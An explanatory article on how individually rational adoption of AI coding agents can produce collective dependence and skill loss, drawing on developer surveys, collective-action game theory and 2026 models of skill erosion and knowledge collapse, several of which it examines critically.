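# Collective Dependence on AI Coding Tools Arising from Individually Rational Adoption

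## How separate decisions can add up to dependence nobody chose

Collective dependence on AI coding tools is a state in which a group of developers can no longer readily work without the tools, although no member chose this for the group. The group may be a team, a company, an open-source project or the whole profession. The idea assumes that each developer or firm has good reasons of its own for handing work to AI, but that their decisions together produce a result none of them would have picked. Social scientists have studied outcomes like this since the 1960s, mostly outside software.

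AI coding tools came in stages. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines while a person types. Chat assistants answer questions and write or explain code on request. Both are coding assistants, meaning that a person still writes the program. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, plan, write, run and change code over many steps with little human input. Delegation means handing a coding task to AI instead of doing it oneself.

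JetBrains, which makes programming software and sells its own AI tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% did so daily. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports a figure closer to dependence. One developer in five wrote no code at all without AI help. That figure still measures habit, because some of those developers could presumably go back to working by hand right away, and a usage survey doesn't distinguish them from the ones who couldn't.

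### What a group can lose

Unaided skill is how well a developer works without AI. It can fall because experienced developers stop practising, which is the starting point for formal models of skill erosion, and it can fail to develop because newcomers delegate the tasks their predecessors learned from. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 61% used it for debugging, compared with 20% for deploying, operating or troubleshooting live systems. So developers mostly delegate work they understand. They are well placed to judge the result, at least for now, but they have stopped practising that work themselves.

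Verification means checking AI-written code by reading it, testing it or reasoning about it. A group can stop verifying even while every member keeps the skill to do it, because checking takes time and nobody rewards it. Loss of skill and loss of verification can also reinforce each other. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents chose the statement that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. That rule is sensible, but what people can easily verify depends on what they know, so the rule would protect them in fewer cases if their skills declined. The question measured attitudes, not how often respondents check code, and as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes, Stack Overflow's respondents volunteer for the survey and may not represent developers worldwide.

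Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it is difficult or expensive, even when a better alternative exists. With coding tools, the word can mean dependence on one vendor or dependence on AI tools in general, and the two are easy to confuse.

Vendor dependence looks fairly weak at present. JetBrains found that between January and May–July 2026, the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% to 39% and the share using Codex rose from 3% to 16%, while the share using Cursor, a rival tool, fell from 18% to 12%. Cursor's loss of a third of its share in about half a year would be unlikely if its customers could not leave. However, developers often use several tools at once, so the shares do not track individual people switching, and a large firm with its own integrations may be much less able to switch than the average suggests. Some products make switching easier, such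 as Junie CLI, an agent from JetBrains (2026) that lets users change between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others with their own access keys.

Being able to switch vendors easily does not reduce dependence on AI tools as such. A team that can replace one agent with another in an afternoon may still be unable to ship anything during a month without agents. Easy switching may even deepen that dependence, because competition between vendors removes a common reason for caution, the fear of being stuck with a bad supplier.

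Not all dependence is a loss. Hardly any working programmer could write by hand the machine instructions that a compiler (the program that translates source code for the processor) produces, and few people think the profession is worse for it. Reliance on AI might be just as harmless. It might also harm the developer some years later, or harm other people, such as a colleague who inherits the code or a customer whose data leaks. These possibilities call for different responses, but people conflate them in much of the public argument about AI coding.

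### Why sensible choices can add up badly

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. A developer who merges code without reading it saves an hour, but if the code is faulty, someone else may spend an hour or several dealing with it. Even a rational, well-informed developer can check less than is best for the group, because the developer doesn't weigh other people's lost time when deciding.

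When everyone is in that position towards everyone else, they can face a collective action problem, in which each person's best choice leads to an outcome worse for all than one they could have reached together. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard illustration in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, which begins with a magazine report on why ice hockey players went without helmets even after one of them suffered a terrible head injury. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage on the ice. Yet players almost always favoured making helmets compulsory when asked in secret ballots, according to a column on Schelling's work in the Taipei Times (2005). Their behaviour and their votes are consistent because, as the teaching site EconPort sets out the game, a team gains an edge by playing without helmets whatever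 the other team does, but when both teams do it, neither has an edge and both face the danger.

The same trap can exist between companies. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) describe developers who must weigh their jobs against doing what they think is right. They observe that employers face a similar bind, since a firm that acts ethically when its competitors don't may lose ground to them. The paper is about unethical products, but delegation creates the same problem at both levels. A developer who checks everything may look slower than colleagues, and the same may happen to a firm that gives its staff time to check when its rivals don't.

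A switching cost is the money, time or output someone must give up to change tools or stop using them. It is a different obstacle from an externality. A freelancer whose code nobody else touches does not burden colleagues but may still be stuck, because relearning to work unaided would mean months of reduced income.

### Ten developers

Suppose ten developers share a codebase, and each can either verify AI-written code or skip verification. In this invented example, skipping saves a developer 3 units of effort, after subtracting the work of fixing any bugs that come back to them. It also creates 1 unit of extra work for each of the other nine, who have to chase faults and deal with code nobody understands.

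If *k* of the others skip verification, a developer who verifies ends up with −*k* and one who skips ends up with 3 − *k*. Skipping is better by 3 for every value of *k*, so all ten developers skip and each ends up with 3 − 9 = −6. If all ten had verified, each would have ended up with 0.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known form of collective action problem. Even if all ten developers understand the payoffs and agree to verify, each gains 3 by quietly breaking the agreement. Partial cooperation is possible but unfair to those who verify. If five developers verify and five skip, those who verify get −5, slightly better than the −6 they would get if everyone skipped, while those who skip get −1. Changing the outcome requires changing the payoffs, such as by adding a penalty larger than 3 for unchecked code.

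Group size also matters. With three developers instead of ten, if everyone skips, each ends up with 3 − 2 = 1, which is better than 0, so the habit is worth having despite the same side effects. An externality alone therefore does not show that a group is worse off; its total harm must exceed the gains.

Suppose instead that a developer who skips gains 3 only if at least five of the other nine also skip, and otherwise loses 3, while the harm to others stays the same. The payoff could plausibly depend on the majority in this way. When most people verify, reviewers send back unread code, and whoever submitted it loses time and standing. Managers set deadlines by the majority's faster pace when most people skip, so a careful developer misses them.

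| Others who skip | Payoff from verifying (both games) | Payoff from skipping: prisoner's dilemma | Payoff from skipping: coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | −4 | −1 | −7 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −6 | −6 |

Each person still gets 0 if everyone verifies and −6 if everyone skips. But this is a coordination game, and both outcomes are now stable because switching alone makes a person worse off. Their payoff falls from 0 to −3 if they skip while everyone else verifies, and from −6 to −9 if they verify while everyone else skips. Which outcome holds depends on where the group started, a property known as bistability.

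In the coordination game, a joint change of habit lasts without enforcement. Once six of the ten team members have switched to verifying, only four still skip it, so the six have no reason to go back and the other four do better by joining them. To make the switch, team members need to meet and have some confidence that the others will follow through. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same meeting has no lasting effect unless somebody checks afterwards that people are verifying.

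*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies both games to AI use in general. It models the choice between careful use and maximal delegation as a prisoner's dilemma, and a small group's choice of norms, such as whether members disclose AI use and record where material came from, as a coordination game. Hila ranks the payoffs but does not measure them, so the analysis shows that such traps are possible but not how common they are. The prisoner's dilemma model is also in tension with Hila's definition of "delegation lock-in", a state in which responsible users give in because holding out puts them at a disadvantage once the majority has opted in. The payoff in that state depends on what most others do, as in a coordination game. If the definition describes software teams correctly, their position is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma implies.

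Real developers also differ from one another, unlike the ten in the example. Hila allows that a lasting minority who care about understanding or accuracy may keep verifying and stop the group from becoming fully dependent. In the example, a developer who would feel worse by more than 3 for shipping unread code keeps reading it, whatever the others do.

### Free riders, thresholds and increasing returns

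The economist Mancur Olson set out the pessimistic case in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who benefit from a common good whether or not they contribute are tempted to free ride and leave the effort to others. As Hila summarises the argument, the temptation grows with the group because each member's share of the benefit shrinks, so small groups organise more easily and large ones need some form of coercion. Well-checked shared code is a common good of this sort, and so is a supply of developers who can work unaided. Every employer would like to have such developers but would prefer that somebody else train them.

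Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water, disputed how widely that logic applies. People in real groups talk, meet again and remember who kept their word, and under those conditions many groups write and enforce their own rules. Ten developers who review each other's work every day are much like Ostrom's communities. But most of the world's developers will never meet, which makes them closer to Olson's large group, so a remedy that works within a team may fail across the profession.

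Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a habit spreads by giving each person a threshold, the share of others who must act before that person joins in. *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI* (Henley, 2026) applies Granovetter's version to developers and cites evidence from Microsoft that adoption spreads through coworkers. If *r*(*t*) is the share who have adopted by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is at most *x*, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). Each round of adoption meets the thresholds of more people, who then adopt in the next round.

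Two teams whose members have almost identical preferences can end up with very different levels of adoption. In a team of ten developers, one might adopt a tool unprompted, another once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to nine. All ten would then adopt, one after another. But if the developer who was waiting for one colleague had waited for two, adoption would have stopped at one person. The level of adoption is therefore poor evidence of how keen the typical member was.

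Brian Arthur, an economist, explained why such a state might then persist. Some technologies have increasing returns: the more people use them, the more useful they become, because users learn from each other, compatible products appear and costs fall. A technology that gets ahead early, perhaps by luck, can keep its lead over a better one. Hila adapts Arthur's formula to AI, writing the value of adoption to one user as

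*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *r* × *n*

where *n* is the number of users, *P* the quality of the results, *C* the cost of the process in effort, and *r* the gain from each further person who works the same way. Hila's addition is that *P* may fall once adoption passes some point, as errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. Suppose that one more user lowers *P*/*C* by 1 and that *r* is 2. Then the tool becomes more attractive to each user while the work it produces gets worse. With *r* below 1, falling quality would make the tool less attractive and slow its spread. Nobody has established which case describes coding, and the formula gives no reason to assume the worse one.

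### Telling the cases apart

One question in judging a particular case is who bears the loss. If a developer delegates and only that developer's skill declines, there is no externality, and the case for interfering is about as strong as for any other risk people take with their own careers. If colleagues or users bear the loss, the developer's consent doesn't settle whether the choice is acceptable. Sometimes an employer makes the decision. If it requires staff to use agents and they lose skills they would need in their next job, it has imposed a loss on them, unless their pay makes up for it.

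It also matters whether the person deciding could have foreseen the loss. A junior developer may knowingly accept slower learning in exchange for a finished project, but one who wrongly believes they are learning at the usual rate has made a mistake that better information might prevent. Foresight is much less likely to prevent harm to others. In the ten-developer dilemma, everyone can foresee the −6 and still has a reason to adopt the tool.

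Returning to careful work benefits the group only if the gains outweigh the losses from switching. Suppose each of the ten developers loses 6 a month by skipping careful work, and would lose 20 once, through retraining and delay, by returning to it. If they all returned together, they would recover that loss in the fourth month. If the one-time loss were 500, recovering it would take about seven years, and a team could reasonably decide not to switch in a field where the tools change every few months.

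## Models of skill loss and the difficulty of returning to unaided work

The ten developers in the earlier example could return to careful work with a fixed, one-time effort. For someone who has come to rely on AI, the effort of returning to unaided work depends on how much skill they have lost and how quickly they can regain it, and it grows while they keep using the tool. Several models published in 2026 derive this effort from the way skill is lost and regained. In these models, under some conditions, a person or a population can settle into either a skilled or a dependent stable state, and dependence is harder to leave than to enter.

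### Skill, payoffs and imitation

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, modelled a large population whose members each do a task either unaided or with AI. Someone who works unaided earns a payoff equal to their skill *s*, which runs from 0 for a person who cannot do the task to 1 for an expert. Someone who works with AI earns

*b* − *c* × *x*

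where *b* is the benefit of AI-assisted work, *x* is the share of people using AI, and *c* measures crowding, the loss of value as more people turn out similar work with the same tools. If *b* is 0.6 and there is no crowding, AI-assisted work is worth 60% of an expert's. The user's own skill makes no difference to it.

While a person works unaided, their skill *s* rises at the rate λ(1 − *s*), so they learn quickly at first and more slowly as they approach mastery. While they use AI, it falls at the rate λ*s*. In the base case λ is 0.2 per review period, which is the time between the points when a person reconsiders how they work. Lambiotte gives a week as an example. With weekly reviews, an expert who hands everything to AI loses half their skill in about three and a half weeks, and a person with no skill who works unaided gets halfway to mastery in the same time. That is very fast for programming,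 and slower rates change some of the results a good deal.

At each review a person looks at one randomly chosen peer. If the peer works the other way, the person copies them with probability

1/2 + 0.4 × (peer's payoff − own payoff)

People have a 70% chance of copying a peer who earns 0.5 more than they do, and a 30% chance of copying one who earns 0.5 less. They compare current earnings and do not work out what they would earn after switching. An AI user who copies an expert gives up the AI but does not acquire the expert's skill.

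### Why returning is harder than adopting

Without crowding, if everyone is an expert earning 1 and one person tries AI and earns *b*, the others tend to follow only if *b* is above 1. AI therefore spreads among experts only if using it earns more than expert work.

Now suppose everyone relies on AI, has lost all skill and earns *b*. One person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, then stops using it. The holdout earns nothing at first and 1 − e^(−λ*t*) after *t* weeks. Until the holdout earns more than *b*, AI users who look at the holdout will probably not follow, and the holdout will probably give up. Anyone who does follow also starts with no skill. Unaided work spreads only if the average holdout wins over more than one AI user before going back to AI.

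A holdout with skill *s* converts others at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.8(*s* − *b*) and goes back to AI at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.8(*b* − *s*). Each holdout goes back exactly once, so the average number of people a holdout converts is the ratio of the first rate to the second, with *s* replaced by the holdout's average skill while holding out. The ratio exceeds one only if that average skill is above *b*.

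Assuming that payoffs have almost no influence on copying gives a rough value for the threshold. Holdouts would then give up at a rate of one half per week, whatever their skill, and their average skill while holding out would be λ/(λ + 0.5), or about 0.29 with λ = 0.2. Lambiotte's full calculation gives 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts give up soonest and so count for less in the average. Lambiotte's simulations were consistent with this. When 20 unskilled holdouts were placed among 10,000 AI users, their chance of leading the population back to unaided work vanished as *b* rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

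So when *b* is between 0.32 and 1, a population stays in whichever state it starts in, expert or dependent. The coordination game among the ten developers has the same bistability, but here it comes from people's own loss of skill. Bistability leads to hysteresis, which means that the effects of a change remain after the change is reversed. If *b* rises above 1 and everyone adopts AI, a fall back to 0.9 or even 0.4 won't bring back unaided work.

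The speed at which skill erodes affects neither threshold. Experts have full skill by definition, and a holdout in a fully dependent population starts from zero however quickly the skill eroded. The speed of relearning does matter for the holdout. When Lambiotte doubled it, the return threshold rose from 0.32 to 0.49, whereas quadrupling the speed of erosion did not change the threshold.

Faster erosion does make it easier for a mixed population to tip into dependence. With *b* at 0.6, the tipping point is 71% adoption if skills erode at 0.1 a week, 59% at 0.2 and 48% at 0.4. Lambiotte argues that training people who go back to unaided work should make a return possible at higher values of *b*. Tools that keep their users mentally engaged slow the erosion, which delays dependence but doesn't make a return possible.

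The outcome also depends on who holds the remaining skill. Lambiotte simulated populations that all began with 70% adoption and an average skill of 0.6. The population returned to unaided work when most of those still working unaided were skilled, but everyone ended up using AI when AI users held most of the skill. Each unit of skill had about three times as much influence if a non-user held it, because AI users keep losing skill until they stop using AI. A company that tracked only its adoption rate and its developers' average skill therefore could not tell whether they would return to unaided work.

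### How a temporary advantage can have lasting effects

People also try other ways of working for reasons besides a peer's earnings, such as curiosity. Lambiotte models this by having people pick a way of working at random in 2% of reviews. Each state then always contains a few people who work the other way, which makes both states easier to disrupt and shrinks the range in which both are stable to 0.48–0.82.

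In a population that starts in the skilled state, the benefit of AI, *b*, rises from 0.6 to 1.2, perhaps because a vendor temporarily cuts its prices, and later returns to 0.6. In 20 simulations of a 15-week boost, every population returned to mostly unaided work. After a 16-week boost, 30% of populations still relied mainly on AI 400 weeks later, and after a 17-week boost, all of them did. People in the populations that still relied on AI had mostly earned close to 1 before the boost and now mostly earned 0.6, though only their skills had changed.

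The critical duration of 16 weeks depends on the settings of the model, which Lambiotte did not calibrate against data. It is about 24 weeks if choices are random in 0.5% of reviews instead of 2%. It is 37 weeks if skills erode at a quarter of the base speed and 11 weeks if they erode at four times that speed.

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, estimated how fast skills erode by fitting a decay curve to a meta-analysis of 53 studies of people who stopped using a skill after training. Cognitive skills reached half of their eventual loss after about 48 days, and physical skills after about 106 days. The cognitive figure corresponds to an erosion rate of about 0.1 a week, half of Lambiotte's base rate, and at that rate the critical duration is 21 weeks. But the people in those studies had stopped completely, whereas developers who use agents still read and discuss code.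 The loss in the studies also levelled off after about a year, while in Lambiotte's model skill fades towards zero.

The model's treatment of relearning is probably its least realistic part when applied to programming. If reaching half of an expert's skill took 35 weeks instead of three and a half, λ for learning would be 0.02, and the return threshold would be about 0.04 by the rough formula. A population that only imitated its better-paid members would then keep using AI even if AI-assisted work were worth a tenth of an expert's.

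### Crowding and divided skills

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) independently developed nearly the same model in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, but gave crowding a larger role. Crowding works against lock-in because each additional user makes AI-assisted work less distinctive and so less valuable. If people change their habits often, both states can be stable only when the skill lost under full reliance is worth more than the originality lost. When crowding is the stronger force, the population settles at a mix of AI users and non-users regardless of its history.

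Lock-in is also weaker when people stick to their habits. Those who work unaided for long stretches keep their skills, so they remain worth copying even while average skill declines. With *c* at 0.25, a version of the model without this difference in skill has two stable states for any *b* between about 0.33 and 0.92. When habits last about as long as skills take to adjust, the range shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96.

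One drawback of lasting habits is that they split the population by skill. Frigerio and colleagues compared populations that all had about 40% adoption and an average skill of about 0.6. Where people switched often, almost everyone had a skill near 0.6, but where they rarely switched, most were close to either full skill or none. For a software company, the divided workforce is safer if a few people who can repair a system by hand are enough in an emergency, but more dangerous if every developer has to judge the AI's output alone.

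More varied AI output can make it harder to return to unaided work, because it reduces the crowding that helps people leave AI. In one of Frigerio and colleagues' examples, more varied output lowered the return threshold from 0.79 to 0.65, so AI had to become considerably worse before people abandoned it. The adoption threshold barely moved, from 0.96 to 0.95.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to code. Frigerio and colleagues include programming among the tasks they consider, but the studies they cite on AI making work more alike are about stories and ideas. A payroll system doesn't lose value because another company's contains similar code, and familiar code may even be easier to maintain. Crowding matters more to a start-up whose product resembles everybody else's. For most programming, *c* is probably small, so crowding would do little to limit lock-in.

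### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reached a more alarming conclusion, that human capability collapses once AI passes a critical level. The title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. The model follows human capability *H* and the share of tasks that people delegate, *D*, both between 0 and 1:

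d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

*K* is the capability of AI relative to human experts. People learn at speed α from the tasks they still do, and forget at speed β in proportion to what they delegate. Delegation grows with strength γ when AI is better than they are, and with strength δ when others delegate. Unlike in Lambiotte's model, learning depends on existing skill, so a person who has lost nearly all their skill relearns very slowly at first. The small constant ε keeps that initial speed above zero.

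In simulations of 100 people, capability stayed above 0.8 when *K* was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 with *K* at 0.85, at 0.16 with *K* at 0.90 and at 0.05 with *K* at 0.95. Park and colleagues place the critical threshold near 0.85, where the drop is steepest. They also tested a rule requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI. With *K* at 0.9, this rule raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. That is 92% more, as they report, but still less than a third of full capability. Raising it above one half required a 40% rule.

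The threshold of 0.85 depends heavily on where the simulations start. Everyone begins with a capability of about 0.8 and delegates about 10% of tasks, so once *K* is above 0.8, AI is better than the typical person from the first step. In the equations themselves, full capability is stable for every *K* below 1, so there is no threshold at 0.85. Park and colleagues' supplementary analysis shows that a population starting at 0.95 and delegating 2% keeps nearly all its capability for *K* right up to 1. They attribute the collapse at lower *K* in the simulations to random fluctuations that push people over the tipping point. Even so, the 0.85 threshold describes people who start at about 0.8, and more skilled developers could keep their capability with better AI.

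The calibration does little to support the threshold either. Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting separately for students, endoscopists, drivers and pilots, using a single measured decline for each. One free parameter can match any single number, so these fits could not have failed, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the fits have no degrees of freedom. Two of the declines are also rough conversions. One turns a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory into a 30% loss, and the other treats 38% of pilots failing a task as a 38% drop in average capability.

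A test against school results looks stronger, but it used each country's internet adoption as the measure of delegation. Park and colleagues fitted the capability equation to mathematics scores from PISA, the international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The fit accounts for about 95% of the variation in scores. Having internet access is very different from handing mathematics to AI, though, and the data end before students had chatbots to do their homework. Because the researchers supplied internet adoption from outside the model, the fit doesn't test the delegation equation, which the model needs to have a tipping point. The average score across OECD countries also fell faster late in the period, by 11 points in the 15 years to 2018 and by 17 in the next four, which included the pandemic.

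Park and colleagues emphasise that their model has only three shared parameters, while two rival models have 16 and 30. But the countries' scores already differed widely in 2003, and three shared parameters cannot produce those gaps, so each country's curve presumably starts from its own score. On the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters (lower is better), the model scores 521 and its rivals 541 and 547. Counting 15 starting values as parameters would add about 69 to the model's score, making it the worst of the three.

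The claim that dependence is irreversible relies on an overestimate of recovery time. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, and they state in their supplement that going from no capability to one half without AI would take about 2,000 time units. Solving their equation with the same settings gives about 92. The larger figure appears to assume that learning stays at its initial speed, but in their model it accelerates as capability returns. Under full delegation, people lose half their capability in about 23 units, so regaining half takes roughly four times as long as losing it. That would be a serious but surmountable obstacle for a software company.

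Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and say that current evidence supports their model's decay rates but not its tipping point. The model is still useful for thinking about relearning, because in it a person with no skill learns slowest at the very start, whereas in Lambiotte's model they learn fastest then. Developers who have forgotten a skill probably relearn it faster than complete beginners learn it, but newcomers who never had it may start slowly, as in Park and colleagues' model.

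### Whether skill loss alone is a collective problem

In Lambiotte's base case, people stay dependent on AI because they are short-sighted and judge unaided work by what a recent holdout earns this week. This is not a collective action problem, because without crowding, nobody's choice changes anybody else's payoff, unlike in the ten developers' prisoner's dilemma. If *b* is 0.6 and everyone depends on AI, each person earns 0.6 but could reach 1 without waiting for the others.

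A person who looked ahead would often leave, as a calculation that is not in Lambiotte's article shows. Suppose someone with no skill discounts future earnings at the rate *r*, so that a payment *t* weeks away is worth e^(−*rt*) of its face value. Staying with AI for good is worth *b*/*r*. Leaving for good brings in 1 − e^(−λ*t*) at time *t*, which is worth λ/(*r*(*r* + λ)) in total. Leaving is better if

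*r* < λ(1 − *b*)/*b*

With λ at 0.2 and *b* at 0.6, the limit is a discount rate of 0.13 a week. Someone who discounted that steeply would value income a year from now at a thousandth of income today, and hardly anyone is that impatient. Less than five weeks after giving up AI, the person would earn as much as they had with it, and after about eleven weeks they would have made up all the lost income.

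Slower relearning changes the result. The table repeats the calculation for three relearning speeds, with *b* at 0.6. The last column gives the break-even value, which is the least that a pound of income received a year from now must be worth today for giving up the tool to pay off.

| Relearning rate λ, per week | Time from no skill to half of full skill | Time to make up lost income | Break-even value of £1 a year away |
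|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 weeks | 11 weeks | £0.001 |
| 0.02 | 35 weeks | 2.1 years | £0.50 |
| 0.004 | 3.3 years | 11 years | £0.87 |

If programming skill takes years to build, a developer who has lost it and is ten years from retirement would lose money by giving up AI tools. So would a younger developer who needed the income soon. It would be sensible for both to keep using the tools, even though they would have been better off never losing the skill.

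In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) model a decision-maker who sets how much a worker uses AI, knowing from the start that it will erode the worker's skill, and who weighs the early gains against the later losses. The worker can still end up less productive than before AI arrived, because the decision-maker values the early gains more. Caosun and Aral use the word "trap" only when the worker is worse off over their whole career than they would have been without AI. They prove that workers who choose for themselves never fall into this trap, because they could have chosen not to use AI at all.

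The trap appears when someone other than the worker decides how much to use AI. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years has the worker use AI for 26% of the work in the long run, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. Under the manager's choice, the worker's skill settles at 0.75 of its potential instead of 0.86. The manager gets the extra output and leaves before the loss of skill shows. A similar conflict arises when the worker's skill is valuable outside the job. An engineer in a city with many employers can take their skill elsewhere, but their current employer has no reason to count that benefit.

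Bistability can persist even with foresight. When AI helps less skilled workers most, the best policy in Caosun and Aral's model can lead novices to complete dependence while experienced workers keep all their skill. A slight increase in the manager's impatience can switch a worker from one path to the other. So dependence is not necessarily a mistake for a novice, and a group can become dependent even when each member chose well for themselves.

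Krakauer models one person who relies more on a tool when it is available and their own competence has slipped. As availability rises, a well-trained user stays competent until it reaches about 0.87 of its maximum, and then loses that competence. Availability must fall to about 0.38 before competence returns. Krakauer also extends the model to a population, but an individual can lose competence this way without any group effect. Nobody has measured the full loop of loss and recovery, and Krakauer rates the present evidence for two stable states as indirect.

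Skill loss can therefore trap people who would be better off giving up AI only if something keeps them from acting on their long-term interest. They may focus on the short term because they cannot see the gains from relearning or cannot afford several weeks or years of low earnings. An employer may set deadlines that nobody can meet while relearning, and may itself fear losing customers to rivals that don't slow down. Or part of the cost may be an externality, meaning that it falls on other people. Crowding is one externality, but it makes AI less attractive as more people use it, so it cannot explain why they stay.

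### Compilers and calculators

Dependence on AI could be as harmless as programmers' dependence on compilers, and Lambiotte's model is consistent with this view when *b* is above 1. AI-assisted work is then better than an expert's unaided work, so a fully dependent population earns more than it would with its skills intact. Anyone who returned to unaided work would lose income at first and never make it up. In the model, this dependence does no harm unless the tool disappears or gets worse.

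If the tool did disappear, a person with no skill would have to relearn from zero. While relearning, they would fall short of an expert's output by a total of 1/λ weeks of expert work, which is five weeks in the base case. With *b* at 1.2, using AI produces 0.2 more per week than expert work, so 25 weeks of use would make up for that loss. If λ were 0.004, the loss would be 250 weeks of expert work and would take 24 years of use to make up. The calculation also omits the possibility that everyone loses the tool at once. A company can replace one developer who cannot work unaided, but not if all the other candidates are in the same position.

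Developers have little risk of losing access to compilers, which run on their own machines and are available for free. Many coding agents run on a vendor's servers and stop working if the vendor withdraws them. Open-weight models reduce this risk because a company can run them itself.

A different objection is that calculators may not erode skill at all. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills, and leaves open whether generative AI will differ. The models are built on the assumption that generative AI does erode skill. Controlled trials have tested that assumption with mixed results. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that access to an AI assistant did not significantly lower later test scores, and that the risk lay mainly in asking for complete answers.

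Park and colleagues attribute the safety of calculators to their narrow scope, but their printed equations do not include scope. Krakauer attributes it to the order of learning. In his account, people who learn arithmetic first can keep the skill while using a calculator, but people who start with a calculator never develop it. He therefore recommends learning to program before using coding agents. This advice may be right, but the model supports it less firmly than it seems to, because even a well-trained user in the model loses competence once availability exceeds 0.87. Calculators on every phone and coding agents left open all day presumably exceed that level.

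The comparison with compilers is weakest where the user must check the tool's work. Nobody needs to understand machine instructions to get good results from a compiler, but a developer who can't judge code may get much less from an agent. Lambiotte tests a variant in which skill raises the payoff from AI, and finds that this makes lock-in less likely. In this variant, skill loss can also hurt people who had good reason to adopt. Suppose the payoff from AI-assisted work is 0.9 + 0.2 × *s*, where *s* is skill. An expert with *s* = 1 who starts using AI gets 1.1, up from 1 unaided. As their skill fades, their payoff falls towards 0.9.

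## Models of losses that fall on other people

Many people in Lambiotte's model would give up AI if they looked further ahead, but foresight doesn't help when the loss falls on somebody else. Three models describe such losses to public knowledge, the training of beginners and the quality of shared work.

### Knowledge that nobody sets out to produce

Suppose a payment service fails about once a week under heavy load. A developer working without AI spends two days on the problem, discovers that a widely used open-source library mishandles timeouts, and works around it. By then the developer understands the fault well enough to write a public bug report in twenty minutes, and does so. A developer with a good coding agent gets a settings change that stops the failures and moves on after ten minutes, without learning that the library caused them. Nobody reports the fault, and other users of the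 library run into it too.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a model around by-products like that report. To succeed at a task, a person needs general knowledge, such as how the library behaves, and specific knowledge, such as how their own service uses it. People share general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes. Specific knowledge concerns one person's situation and is new each time.

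The model measures both kinds of knowledge by their precision. Someone with precision *p* gets that part of the task right with probability *G*(*p*) = 2Φ(√*p*) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance and a precision of 4 gives 95%. The precision of specific knowledge is

*Y* = *Y*₀ + *u* × *e* + *A*

where *Y*₀ is what the person knows at the start, *e* is their effort, *u* is how much they learn from each unit of effort, and *A* is the precision of the AI's advice. The same effort adds a little to the precision of public knowledge, *X*. If *n* people share what they learn,

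1/*X*(*t* + 1) = 1/(*X*(*t*) + *v* × *n* × *e*) + *D*

where *v* is how much public knowledge each unit of effort yields and *D* is how fast that knowledge goes out of date. Each person's expected payoff is

*w*₁*G*(*X*) + *w*₂*G*(*X*)*G*(*Y*) − *e*^α/α

The first term is the value of getting the general part right, the second is the extra value of getting both parts right, and the third is the cost of effort. Getting only the specific part right is worth nothing.

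People choose the effort at which the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost:

*w*₂*G*(*X*) × *u* × *G*′(*Y*) = *e*^(α−1)

People treat public knowledge, *X*, as fixed because one person's contribution to it is negligible. Better AI advice raises precision, *Y*. Extra precision is worth less to someone who already has plenty, so *G*′(*Y*) falls and people make less effort. More public knowledge raises *G*(*X*), which leads people to make more effort.

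Short-sightedness doesn't cause the problem in this model. The people in it live for only one period, but they would choose the same effort if they lived forever, because the specific part of each task is new and one bug report makes no noticeable difference to the public knowledge they would use later.

### When public knowledge collapses

When people put in less effort, public knowledge shrinks. That makes effort less rewarding, so people put in even less. Acemoglu and colleagues use the term "knowledge collapse" for the state in which no public knowledge is left.

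Whether a small stock of knowledge recovers depends on α. Keeping a small stock *X* from shrinking takes effort proportional to *X*², but people make an effort proportional to *X*^(1/(2(α−1))). If α is below 1.25, the second exponent is larger than 2, so effort falls faster than the amount needed as *X* shrinks, and the stock shrinks toward zero.

That condition is demanding because it requires effort to fall by more than 4% when the reward for it falls by 1%. Halving the reward would then remove at least about 94% of the effort. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate this response for any occupation. Such a strong response is more plausible for optional work, such as writing bug reports, than for learning in general.

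When α is below 1.25 and AI advice is not too accurate, the model has two stable states, one with plenty of public knowledge and one with none. Above a critical accuracy, only the state with no public knowledge remains. When α is above 1.25, public knowledge recovers from any low point, but more accurate advice still lowers the level at which it settles. That level approaches zero as accuracy rises without limit.

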